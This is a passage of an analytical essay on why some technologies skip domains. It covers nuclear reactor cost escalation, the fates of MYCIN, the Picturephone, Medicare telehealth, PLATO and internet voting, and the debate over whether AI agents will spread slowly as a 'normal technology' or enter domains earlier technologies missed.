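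Large projects built on site often overrun, and nuclear plants do so more often and by more than other power plants. Utilities roughly doubled the size of a typical reactor between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, partly to save money, but the Energy Information Administration's analysis suggests that longer construction cancelled the saving. Other things being equal, a reactor 25% larger should have cost 12% less per kilowatt, but larger reactors took 18% longer to build, and plants with longer schedules cost more.

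### France and China

French costs also at least doubled, even though France had a single state utility and a centralised regulator, which makes it hard to blame the whole problem on American courts and regulators. The French rise also followed a different pattern. Liu reports in *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power* that costs stayed roughly stable within each design and rose when the utility moved to a larger and more complicated one. The head of the utility said that when engineers had a good idea during construction, he saved it for the next series and left the current one unchanged.

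The Breakthrough Institute replies that the newer designs also reflect safety requirements. The latest French reactor, the EPR, has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. Strict rules make every plant more expensive even when they are stable, and changing rules also prevent builders from learning by repetition. The American programme had both problems, and the French one mostly had the first.

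China is the most important exception to rising costs. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, Nature, 2025) compiles the construction costs of the country's reactors, of which 58 were operating in 2024. Chinese costs had halved by the early 2000s and have been fairly stable since, while American costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. In a talk, Liu put recent Chinese reactors at roughly $1,800 to $2,500 per kilowatt, less than a quarter of Vogtle's overnight cost.

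Liu and colleagues mainly credit Chinese manufacturers, who gradually replaced expensive imports. China first bought foreign reactors and made the simpler parts itself, then moved on to safety-critical components such as reactor cores. Some Chinese parts cost half as much as imported ones. Stable regulation, guaranteed electricity prices and cheap state loans also helped. Chinese builders usually finish a reactor in five to six years.

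China's falling costs challenge the American experience less than they first appear to. Liu said in the talk that the analysis found very little learning of the usual kind. Construction firms with more experience got faster at building the structure but slower at installing equipment, and the second reactor at a site took about as long as the first. Costs fell largely because Chinese parts and labour are cheap, as in most Chinese industries. Chinese builders charged about twice as much to build the same design in Pakistan, which suggests that other countries could not get Chinese costs just by buying a Chinese reactor.

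The data are also uncertain. Liu assembled them from news reports, yearbooks and environmental filings, because nobody publishes audited costs. The filings usually give total investment, so Liu assumed an interest rate of 3.5% to estimate the overnight cost. If state companies borrow at lower rates, the actual overnight costs are higher. Companies also calculate their own share of domestic content and publicise it as an achievement. That share rose over time, so its effect is hard to separate from other trends. These problems could change the estimates considerably, but only enormous errors would close a gap of more than four to one with Vogtle.

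South Korea's costs also fell, by about half between a first reactor begun in 1972 and two begun in 1997, before rising slightly. The utility reported these figures, and they have not been independently audited. Pielke argues from the Korean and Chinese examples that rising cost was a policy choice. The examples show that it was avoidable in some places. But China and South Korea differed from the United States in wages, ownership and industrial structure as well as regulation, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered most.

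### What the new American programme can test

In May 2025 President Trump set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050 and ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. That October the government and the owners of Westinghouse announced a partnership to build at least $80 billion of reactors. $80 billion would pay for between six and seven reactors at Vogtle's overnight cost. Technology companies want steady power for their data centres, and Microsoft has backed the reopening of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island.

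Restarting a closed reactor provides almost no evidence about construction cost, because the owner has already paid for most of the plant. A restart does provide evidence about demand, since it shows that a customer will pay enough to cover repairs and running costs. New orders would also be ambiguous evidence about construction cost. If a technology company pays more for constant power than a utility would, the gain per unit in the adoption condition rises, and somebody may order a reactor that costs as much as Vogtle.

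Speeding up licensing would test only part of the argument that regulation stopped nuclear power. The Energy Information Administration found that about three-quarters of the rise in the real cost of reactors was in overnight cost, which excludes interest. Quicker approval might save on interest and reduce uncertainty, but it would not by itself make workers install concrete faster. An earlier reform of this kind seems to have backfired. From the 1990s, a utility could get permission to build and operate a reactor in a single step by submitting a complete design. At Vogtle, parts of the design proved difficult to build, and every change to it needed extra approvals.

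A series of identical reactors would be a much better test. The US Department of Energy says it would take five to ten orders for one design to justify investment by suppliers and produce substantial learning. Vogtle 4 cost less than Vogtle 3, and at the Korean-built Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, the fourth reactor cost half as much as the first. The US Navy has long combined strict safety rules with repeated designs. The first Virginia-class submarine cost about $2.8 billion in 2004 dollars, and later ones cost less than $2 billion. These cases suggest that strict rules don't prevent learning if the rules stay the same, although submarines are built in permanent shipyards for a steady customer.

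To tell the explanations apart, one American builder would need to construct at least five reactors from finished drawings, with the safety rules fixed before work starts and independent auditors publishing the cost of each. If rule changes were the main problem, later reactors should cost far less than Vogtle, and workers should install steel and concrete at rates closer to those in the guidelines. If costs stay near $10,000 per kilowatt and productivity stays low, the likelier causes are the difficulty of building reactors on site, poor management, or the strictness of the fixed rules. Testing whether strictness was the cause would take a second series under looser rules, which the public might well refuse.

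## Do skipped domains stay skipped? The record of computing

Reactors mostly became more expensive, so nobody knows which of nuclear power's missing uses would have returned at a tenth of the price. Computing is a better test of whether failed uses stay abandoned, because computers and data lines have become cheaper almost continuously since the 1960s. A use that failed only because computers or data lines were too expensive should have come back by now, so one that is still absent must face some other obstacle.

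That is a reason to separate temporary skips from lasting ones. A temporary skip is evidence about the prices, equipment and rules of its time, but one that continues after all of these have changed a great deal is evidence about the work itself.

### Diagnosis by computer

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious infections. A doctor typed in facts, and the program applied several hundred if-then rules drawn from specialists' experience to recommend antibiotics and doses.

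In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, two less senior doctors and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

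The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The faculty specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, with an average of 55.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the result shows only that it was about as good as a specialist. The raters also disagreed with each other. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, four of the eight raters had prescribed the same drug as the program.

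MYCIN's gain over ordinary care was smaller than these scores suggest. The county hospital doctors who had treated the patients also chose drugs that worked against the infection in all ten cases, but they overprescribed. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN would have been useful mostly for sparing patients unnecessary drugs, rather than for preventing missed diagnoses.

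Hospitals never adopted MYCIN. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described the program as running only in a research setting, and three years later Yu and colleagues still listed cost, legal questions and doctors' acceptance as unresolved. The usual explanation is that a consultation took about half an hour of typing, because MYCIN had no connection to the hospital's records. This problem did not show up in the evaluation because the researchers had already compiled a detailed summary of each patient.

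PUFF, a program built with MYCIN's software, supports that explanation. It went into routine use at a San Francisco hospital, where it interpreted lung-function tests. It took measurements directly from the testing equipment and produced a report for a doctor to correct and sign. But its job was also narrower and less dangerous than MYCIN's, so the data connection may not have been the only reason it was adopted.

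Nearly all American hospitals had electronic records by the mid-2010s, after the federal government began paying hospitals to install them. Automatic warnings about drug interactions then became routine, but general diagnosis programs did not. Much of what doctors knew about their patients was still in free-text notes, and software that could read those reliably arrived more than forty years after MYCIN's test. Programs that read medical images were easier to introduce because scanners already produced the data in digital form.

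### Video calls

AT&T launched its Picturephone service in Pittsburgh in July 1970. Company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and 3 million by the mid-1980s, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. The first set cost $160 a month, about $1,300 in 2025 money, which included 30 minutes of video calls. A customer who used only those minutes paid more than $5 a minute.

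The picture was black and white, about five inches square, and used roughly 300 times as much bandwidth as the sound. Each line needed three pairs of wires instead of one, with an amplifier every mile. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets, so a subscriber could call at most 32 others. Like early electric cars, the product needed a network that was not worth building for so few buyers. AT&T cut the monthly price to $75, but the service peaked at 453 customers in early 1973, and the company stopped trying to sell it nationwide that year.

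A. Michael Noll, a communications researcher, argued in *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) that most people had little need to see the person they were calling, and that for some the picture had negative value. He drew on AT&T's market research and his own experience of visual communication, and concluded that cost was not the problem. AT&T's next attempt seemed to bear him out. In 1992 the company introduced a colour videophone that worked on an ordinary telephone line. Tech Monitor reported that sales did not rise much when AT&T cut the price from $1,500 to $1,000 the following January. Kraut and Fish (1995), in *Prospects for video telephony*, replied that Noll had overstated the failure, that costs and standards were improving, and that people at home would probably use video for routine social calls. Theirs was a minority view for some time, and a column in Forbes (2007) still suggested that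 video telephones would never take off.

Within a few years video calling was common. People had bought broadband connections and smartphones with cameras for other reasons, and better compression had reduced the data a call needed. A video call now cost almost nothing extra, and most of the people anyone wanted to call already had the equipment.

The price cut of 1993 was therefore a weak test. The screen was still hardly bigger than a cigarette packet, the picture was still jerky, and there was almost nobody to call. Noll was probably right that video adds little to a typical call, since plenty of people still prefer to talk without a picture, but a small gain is enough when video is free. The first people to find it worthwhile were those with the most to gain. Invention & Technology dismissed internet video as a niche product, popular with homesick expatriates in Silicon Valley, but that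 niche was an early sign of the market Kraut and Fish had expected.

### Medical visits and the Medicare rule

By 2020 many patients had the equipment for a video consultation at home. For Americans in traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, the main obstacle seemed to be a payment rule. Medicare generally paid for a remote visit only if the patient was in a rural area and travelled to a clinic or hospital for it. Only 0.3% of people in traditional Medicare used telehealth in 2016, according to KFF's *Medicare and Telehealth*.

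In March 2020 the government waived most of the restrictions. Patients could now take part from home, anywhere in the country, and in some cases by ordinary telephone. ASPE's *Medicare Beneficiary Use of Telehealth Visits* (2020), from a research office in the US health department, reports that telehealth rose from 0.1% of primary care visits in February to 43.5% in April.

Technology had hardly changed in two months, but the waivers coincided with an epidemic that made waiting rooms dangerous, so the rise in remote visits is not a clean test of the rule. The collapse of ordinary visits also inflated the remote share. Doctors provided about 1.28 million remote visits a week in April, out of roughly 2.9 million in total. Those remote visits would have been 27% of the roughly 4.7 million weekly visits in February.

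The years after the emergency are a better test, because the danger of infection fell while the waivers mostly stayed in place. CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026), from the agency that runs Medicare, gives the share of patients who had at least one remote service, among those who used any service that could be remote:

| Year | Share with a telehealth service |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 48% |
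| 2021 | 34% |
| 2022 | 29% |
| 2023 | 25% |
| 2024 | 25% |
| 2025 | 23% |

The share of visits settled much lower, since most of these patients also see doctors in person. Becker's Hospital Review's *Telehealth plateaus in primary care* reports that Epic, a medical records company, analyzed 411 million primary care visits and found that telehealth's share has stayed at 6 to 7% since mid-2023. The old rule had therefore been keeping perhaps six or seven in every hundred primary care visits from taking place by telehealth. The virus accounted for most of the rest of April's 43.5%.

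The payment rule had blocked far more remote care in mental health. MedPAC (2023), which advises Congress on Medicare, found that in 2022 half of common psychotherapy sessions were remote, compared with 6% of common office visits. *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase* (Lee, Chun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in Medicare claims from January 2021 to June 2024, with remote shares of 43.8% for behavioural health and 9.1% for a group of specialties that includes primary care. A therapist mostly needs to talk to the patient, but even without the payment rule a family doctor often needs to listen to a chest or take blood.

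The contrast is partly due to differences in the rules as well as in the work. Congress made coverage of remote mental health care permanent but extended coverage of other remote care for months or a couple of years at a time, so other doctors had less reason to invest in it. The amount paid also mattered. *Does Paying the Same Sustain Telehealth?* reviews laws that require equal payment for remote and in-person visits. It describes a study of community health centres, where telehealth had settled at 42% of visits by April 2021 in states with such laws and 29% in states without them.

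The old restrictions briefly returned when Congress let the waivers lapse on 30 September 2025, during a budget dispute. Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown*, compared the first 17 days of October with the preceding three months. The telehealth share of visits fell by 24% in traditional Medicare and by 13% in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that the old restrictions do not bind. The difference between the two declines is a rough measure of the restrictions' effect. It may be too low, because some clinicians probably stopped offering video to all their older patients, and because others kept offering it in the hope that Congress would pay them later. After another short lapse in January 2026, Congress extended the waivers to the end of 2027 and covered the gap retroactively, according to the Pennsylvania Office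 of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*.

One argument for keeping the restrictions on telehealth was that convenient visits would multiply and drive up spending. Lee and colleagues found no sign of this. From before the pandemic to after it, total visits fell by 14% in the mostly surgical specialties that used telehealth least and by 18% in behavioural health, which used it most. Other researchers have found small increases in places or health systems with heavy telehealth use, so the effect on spending is not quite settled, but it does not look large.

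### Computers in classrooms

Engineers at the University of Illinois began building PLATO, a system for teaching by computer, in 1960. By the 1970s students worked through lessons on touch-sensitive screens and got an immediate response to each answer. Its chief inventor, Donald Bitzer, planned to connect 4,000 terminals to one large computer to bring the cost of an hour's lesson close to that of ordinary teaching. The Illinois network reached about a thousand terminals. The Educational Testing Service evaluated PLATO in community colleges and found that students liked the system but learned about as much as they did without it. Control Data, the computer company that sold PLATO commercially, invested hundreds of millions of dollars and recovered little.

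Cheap personal computers did not bring regular computer use to most American classrooms. Public schools had about one computer for every five pupils by 2000. Yet the education historian Larry Cuban estimated in 1999 that fewer than two in ten teachers used computers in class several times a week, and that four or five in ten never did. In *Oversold and Underused* (2001), he found the same pattern in Silicon Valley, where schools had plenty of machines. Many of the teachers used computers at home and to prepare lessons, so dislike of the technology was a poor explanation.

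Cuban blamed the way schools work. A high school teacher had five classes a day of roughly 50 minutes each, a syllabus to finish and tests to prepare for. Teachers who did use computers mostly fitted them into the lessons they already gave. Reorganising the school day around software would have been co-invention, and few schools had the time or freedom for it. The need for similar co-invention kept the most complicated computing centres on mainframes.

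His figures on use are now out of date. During the pandemic most American school districts gave every pupil a laptop or tablet, and many kept doing so. The evidence that the devices improve learning is much weaker. In a randomised trial in rural Peruvian primary schools, economists found no improvement in mathematics or language from providing laptops.

Software that does some of the teaching has had better results. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian studied after-school centres in Delhi whose software adjusted exercises to each child's level. Places were awarded by lottery, and within five months the winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.23 higher in Hindi than the losers. These are large gains, closer to what PLATO promised. But the children attended after school and also had a human assistant, so the study does not show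 that the same software would work as well in an ordinary lesson. Although computers have entered the classroom, software that does part of the teaching is still uncommon there.

### Why voting did not follow banking online

People who pay their bills by phone often wonder why they can't vote that way. A bank can tolerate some fraud because it knows who ordered each payment, the customer can check the statement, and the bank can refund a loss. A secret ballot removes these protections on purpose. Once officials have separated a ballot from the voter's name, they can't look up how that person meant to vote. Voters can't be given proof of how they voted either, because they could then sell their votes.

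The damage, D in the adoption condition, also differs. For a bank, it is roughly the money taken from an account. In an online election, someone who infects thousands of phones or breaks into the central server could change enough votes to decide the result. Even a false rumour of such an attack could do harm if officials had no paper ballots to recount. Voting online saves most voters an hour or so every few years, though the gain is much larger for people who are abroad or have a disability. Cheaper computers don't change the damage or the gain.

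In 2010 Washington, D.C. invited outsiders to attack an internet voting system before using it in an election. Within 48 hours a team from the University of Michigan had taken control of the server and altered every ballot. Officials took about two days to notice, although the attackers had set the site to play their university's fight song to each voter. The city dropped its plan to accept votes online. In 2018 the US National Academies advised against returning marked ballots over the internet, though many states still allow it for some military and overseas voters.

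Estonia is the main exception. It has offered internet voting since 2005, when about 2% of voters used it. In the 2023 parliamentary election, just over half of all votes were cast online. Estonians sign an encrypted ballot with a national digital identity, and officials remove the signature before decrypting the vote. Anyone can vote again, and only the last vote counts, which partly protects people who voted under pressure.

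Security researchers who rebuilt the system in a laboratory in 2014 showed that malicious software could steal votes, and urged Estonia to stop using it. In 2017 a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 identity cards forced the government to suspend their digital certificates. Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker changed an Estonian election result. This is less reassuring than a clean record at a bank would be, because bank customers can spot theft on their statements and voters get no equivalent record.

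Digital identity was an important complement to internet voting in Estonia, but it has not been enough elsewhere. Norway also has widely used electronic identification and high trust in government. It tried internet voting in some municipalities in 2011 and 2013, found little effect on turnout, and stopped amid political disagreement and security concerns. Switzerland suspended its trials in 2019 after researchers found serious flaws in the software, and resumed them on a limited scale in 2023.

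### What ended each skip

| Use | Early attempt | What ended the skip |
|---|---|---|
| General diagnosis programs | MYCIN, 1970s | Nothing for over forty years, though electronic records removed one obstacle |
| Video calls | Picturephone, 1970 | Price, after people had bought the networks and cameras for other purposes |
| Remote medical visits | Restricted Medicare coverage, from 2001 | A changed rule, fully in psychotherapy and only slightly in primary care |
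| Computers in classrooms | PLATO, from 1960 | Price, for the machines; nothing yet for software that teaches much of the lesson |
| Internet voting | Trials from about 2000 | Nothing, except in Estonia, where a national digital identity helped |

Removing one obstacle to a technology often reveals another. Medicare's telehealth waiver worked within weeks because patients already had phones and cameras, and it would have done much less in 1995. In primary care, lifting the restrictions exposed the need for physical examinations. Similarly, when computers became cheap, the school timetable turned out to be an obstacle that the price of PLATO had hidden. A promoter may therefore be right about the current obstacle and still be wrong about what will happen when it is removed.

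The length of time a domain has been skipped is a poor guide to whether the skip will last. Video calls came into general use about forty years after the Picturephone, which is longer than anyone has been trying to hold elections online. Internet voting is still the better candidate for a lasting skip, because its main obstacle is the need to keep ballots secret, and cheaper computing will not remove that obstacle. A good cryptographic method might remove it, if the method protected voters whose own phones were infected.

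These five cases cannot show how often skipped domains reopen. They are famous failures, which biases the sample toward domains that did reopen. People remember the Picturephone, for example, largely because video calls later succeeded. The sample also leaves out uses that computing entered at the first attempt, such as payroll, and most of the evidence is American. The cases are not independent either, since the smartphones and broadband that made video calls cheap also allowed Medicare patients to see a doctor from home.

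## The view that AI will skip domains as earlier technologies did

Cheaper computers did not by themselves bring remote medicine or online voting, because payment rules held back the first and the need for a secret ballot held back the second. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to meet similar obstacles in most of the economy. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, they argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change the economy over decades because people and organisations change slowly. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word does not mean minor.

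### Four stages with separate speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its economic effects into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals start to use the products, and then organisations, laws and habits adapt. Narayanan's slide presentation for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, pairs each stage with a measure of progress and the main things that slow it down.

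| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps professionals | Able models are still unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning takes time; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

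Faster progress at one stage need not speed up the next. If a laboratory doubles a model's benchmark score in a month, hospitals still have to train staff and legislatures have to amend the law. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) therefore write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change readers' minds about the argument.

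### Why dangerous work changes slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption in risky fields is their earlier list of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour. Courts, for example, use it to estimate who will reoffend, and insurers use it to estimate risk. Most of these programs apply regression, a statistical method more than a century old, to a small set of hand-picked variables. Few use more complex methods from the past few decades, and none uses transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slow adoption mainly to safety concerns, because the harder a model is to understand, the harder it is to find its mistakes before people depend on it. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, for instance, relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

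Safety may not be the main cause of the long lag shown in the list. Complex methods may be little better than simple ones at predicting what people will do. The sociologist Matthew Salganik organised a contest in which 160 teams used thousands of variables to predict how children's lives would turn out, and the best entries only slightly beat a simple model with four variables. Where that is so, g in the adoption condition is small, and the old method would survive even in a field with no danger.

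The argument about learning from use is stronger. DeepMind's AlphaZero program taught itself to play chess better than any human within hours, because it could play millions of games against itself and losing did no harm. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could expand testing only as far as earlier tests had shown to be safe. Most jobs that people want to give agents, such as booking travel or answering customers, are less dangerous than driving, but Narayanan and Kapoor think mistakes in them are still too harmful for agents to learn freely by trial and error.

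If an agent handles n cases without a serious error, we can be about 95% confident that its serious error rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 supervised cases without a serious error. A hospital department that allows the agent 100 closely supervised cases a month would need 25 years, but 100 such departments sharing their results would need three months. The speed limit therefore depends heavily on whether organisations pool their experience. Narayanan and Kapoor expect pooling to be difficult because of privacy rules and because organisations do the same work differently.

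### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so a model trained on text does not learn it. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 article in The Gradient by a journalist and an AI researcher, reports that both writers kept finding questions that no book or website answered well, but that some expert could answer easily and had never written up. If agents can learn such things only on the job, they will have to do so sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm.

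The blogger theahura (2026) replies in *AI is not a normal technology* that companies can pay people to be recorded while they work, and train the next model on the recordings. This is a good objection to the claim that unwritten knowledge is out of reach, though recordings capture what people do better than why they do it. Recording also has a fixed cost, which is probably trivial when spread over an occupation with a million workers but may never be recovered for a job that forty people in the country do, each in a different way. Unwritten knowledge is therefore a reason to expect agents to reach common, standardised jobs first, which is a narrower claim than Narayanan and Kapoor's.

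### Passing the exam and doing the job

In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think the score revealed very little about whether it could practise law, because the exam mostly rewards recalling and applying legal knowledge, which language models are good at. They add that the tasks easiest to test are often the ones that matter least. It is easy to check whether a program has sorted legal requests into the right categories, but harder to judge its legal arguments, because good lawyers will disagree about how to argue a case.

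*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference, described how a Princeton team scored agents on ten to twelve measures of reliability. These covered whether an agent gives the same result every time, copes with small changes in its surroundings and can tell that it has failed, and whether its failures can be undone. Over about two years of new models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

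An agent that is right 70% of the time might always succeed at 70 kinds of task out of 100, in which case an employer could safely hand over those 70. Or it might fail unpredictably at three tasks in ten, of any kind, so that somebody has to verify everything. The checking cost, meaning the cost of having a person or another system verify an agent's work, then applies to every task and may cancel the saving. This distinction is useful, but the result depends on how the team, whose leader had already taken a position, chose and combined its measures. An employer who can check work cheaply may also care much more about the rise in accuracy.

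### Inventors, users and the slowest task

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the debate, describes his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* as an important influence on their essay. Ding argues that countries gained most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it widely, whether or not they invented it first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and standardised machine parts, which helped many industries use new machinery. In the 1980s Japan seemed to be ahead in electronics, but American universities trained more computer engineers and American industry adopted computers more widely.

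These are a few cases, and the countries differed in many other ways. They also explain which countries pulled ahead, not which domains a technology will miss. But Ding's argument adds that the length of a delay depends partly on policy, as India's railways also suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accordingly want governments to pay for things like training and open data, which make AI more useful.

Economists have a separate reason to expect modest gains. William Baumol observed in the 1960s that when some sectors become more productive and others don't, the slow ones take up a growing share of the economy and hold back its growth. Suppose people spend half their working hours writing and half building, and want the products of each in fixed proportion. If AI makes writing 100 times faster, work that took 100 hours takes 50.5, so output doesn't quite double. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and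 Charles Jones applied the same reasoning to research, where people would still have to run the experiments even if a program could read every paper instantly.

This is an argument about total output, and it would hold even if agents entered almost every office. It also requires at least one essential task to stay slow. In 2023, The Gradient's candidates for what would keep tasks slow included several technical limits that now look less plausible. For example, it took OpenAI's lack of plans to train GPT-5 for some time as a sign of such limits, but OpenAI released GPT-5 two years later. Its better candidates were regulation and physical work, such as construction and nursing.

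### Where the boundary would run

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will continue to spread slowly in high-consequence work, where a single error can cause death, serious injury or large irreversible loss. They do not expect whole industries to stay closed to AI. In insurance, one program may read scanned forms while another decides claims, and they warn regulators against treating the two as equally risky. On this view, agents would do some tasks but not others within most domains.

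Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) made this view more precise in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, with a model of software engineering. They chose this field because coding agents have spread unusually fast in it and few regulations restrict their use. The model splits the job into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. Agents have taken over much of the building. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases.

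The figures fit the model reasonably well. Narayanan estimates that building was perhaps a third of the original work. If agents do that third eight times faster and the rest takes as long as before, output rises by about 41%. Even instant building would raise it by only 50%. The match is rough because lines of code are a poor measure of speed. The prediction also assumes that people still do the deciding and delivering. If agents also halved the time those take, output would rise by about 170%.

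Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why people will keep those parts of the work. Once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use AI to make it, so the advantage moves to decisions AI can't yet make. And society can require, through law and professional norms, that a person answer for the result. The second reason is as much a recommendation as a forecast. They cite nuclear power as a technology that public backlash held back, though in the United States construction costs and weak demand did more to end new orders.

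Another reason agents might never fully take over some work is that the rival method improves along with them. A company deciding whether to let an agent work alone will compare it with an employee who uses the same AI. Each new model improves both, so the gain from removing the person may stay small for a long time. Narayanan describes this as a race between people assisted by AI and AI acting alone, and thinks people can win it. They have already lost it in chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing to a strong program. Narayanan and Kapoor believe few jobs resemble chess, and much of their forecast depends on that belief.

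### What would count against the view

Some of their claims are easy to test. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also said they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it, and called the rate of adoption a key measure to watch. If unsupervised agents spread quickly through high-consequence work, that would be strong evidence against their view. This is the most relevant test, but it is hard to run because data on poorly supervised AI in such work is lacking, a gap they called critical in 2026.

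The general thesis is harder to refute. Narayanan and Kapoor call it almost a tautology for readers who share their picture of how technology affects society, and by their account no advance in capability alone counts against it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), however, suggests that planners should revise forecasts of slow change if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they automate more than half of AI research. The thesis needs intermediate tests like these, just as the missing-complements explanation needed a time limit, because otherwise it would be hard to tell whether it was wrong.

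*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, argues that AI that improves itself would be an exception. It predicts that within two to ten years AI will start a cycle of self-improvement and become capable enough to make the supposed limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits lie outside the laboratory. Clinical trials, for example, often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, no matter how clever the drug's designer is. But they concede in a footnote to the 2025 guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if self-improvement succeeds.

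### How the argument has held up

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with past technologies is open to dispute. One survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, and that computers were expensive while a chatbot could be free. Hours of use are the better measure of economic effect, but the low price is a real difference and one reason to expect AI to spread faster. Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in two months but took another year to reach 200 million. That slowdown did not last, as OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

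Another of their examples partly weakens their argument. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Users' habits had barely changed in the meantime, so much of the delay came from a product design that one company could fix in a single release.

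The limits of agents have moved as well. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest. Fourteen months later they accepted that agents had taken over most of the coding, and shifted their argument to the work that comes before and after it. This is consistent with the original four stages, but a critic could fairly ask whether the argument will shift again when agents test and maintain software reliably. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They see a widening gap between tasks with easily verified results, where progress has been rapid, and open-ended tasks. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers agents had written.

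Even if the argument is right about speed, slow adoption is different from permanent absence, and Narayanan forecasts delay. He said in July 2026 that today's models could already transform the economy, that the remaining barriers would fall over perhaps a couple of decades, and that "we will definitely get there." Kapoor and colleagues go further and treat each bottleneck as something to reform, asking, for example, whether computer simulation could shorten drug testing. The people most associated with the comparison to electricity therefore expect AI to spread more like the factory motor, which arrived late and then took over, than like the electric furnace.

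## The view that AI agents will enter domains earlier technologies could not

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy because organisations adapt slowly. Their opponents mostly agree that adapting is hard, but expect AI agents to do much of it themselves. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, whereas an agent may be able to write the software and training plans an office needs before it can use agents. If so, electricity and computing are poor guides to how many domains agents will skip.

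### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early form of this view in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He compared the chatbots of the time to a clever employee five minutes into a new job, who hasn't yet read the company's documents or met the team. He expected AI companies to soon enable models to absorb that background, work on one problem for weeks, and use a computer as people do. With these abilities, a model would become a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company like a new employee and does any job a person could do from home.

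Aschenbrenner thought that weaker models would need a lot of tedious integration work, which he called "schlep", but that the finished agent would need little. Many firms might still be rebuilding their systems for the weaker models when the agent arrived, so the economic gain could come in a jump.

Agents have since at least learned to use a computer. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that in early 2026 ordinary users began letting agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code manage their calendars, edit their files and control their web browsers. People who are not software developers are the fastest-growing group of Codex users.

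Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) went beyond remote jobs in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*. Their company builds simulated workplaces where agents can practise, and it aims to automate all labour, for which the world pays about $60 trillion a year. In October 2025 they argued in *The future of AI is already written* that full automation is inevitable. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the essay ends with a recruitment notice.

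### How an agent could lower the fixed cost

Earlier technologies needed new complements in almost every domain. Overhead wires for freight trains did not help farms, and a lathe with its own motor was no use to a textile mill. Each domain therefore had its own fixed cost of adaptation (F in the adoption condition), and domains with little volume often could not cover it.

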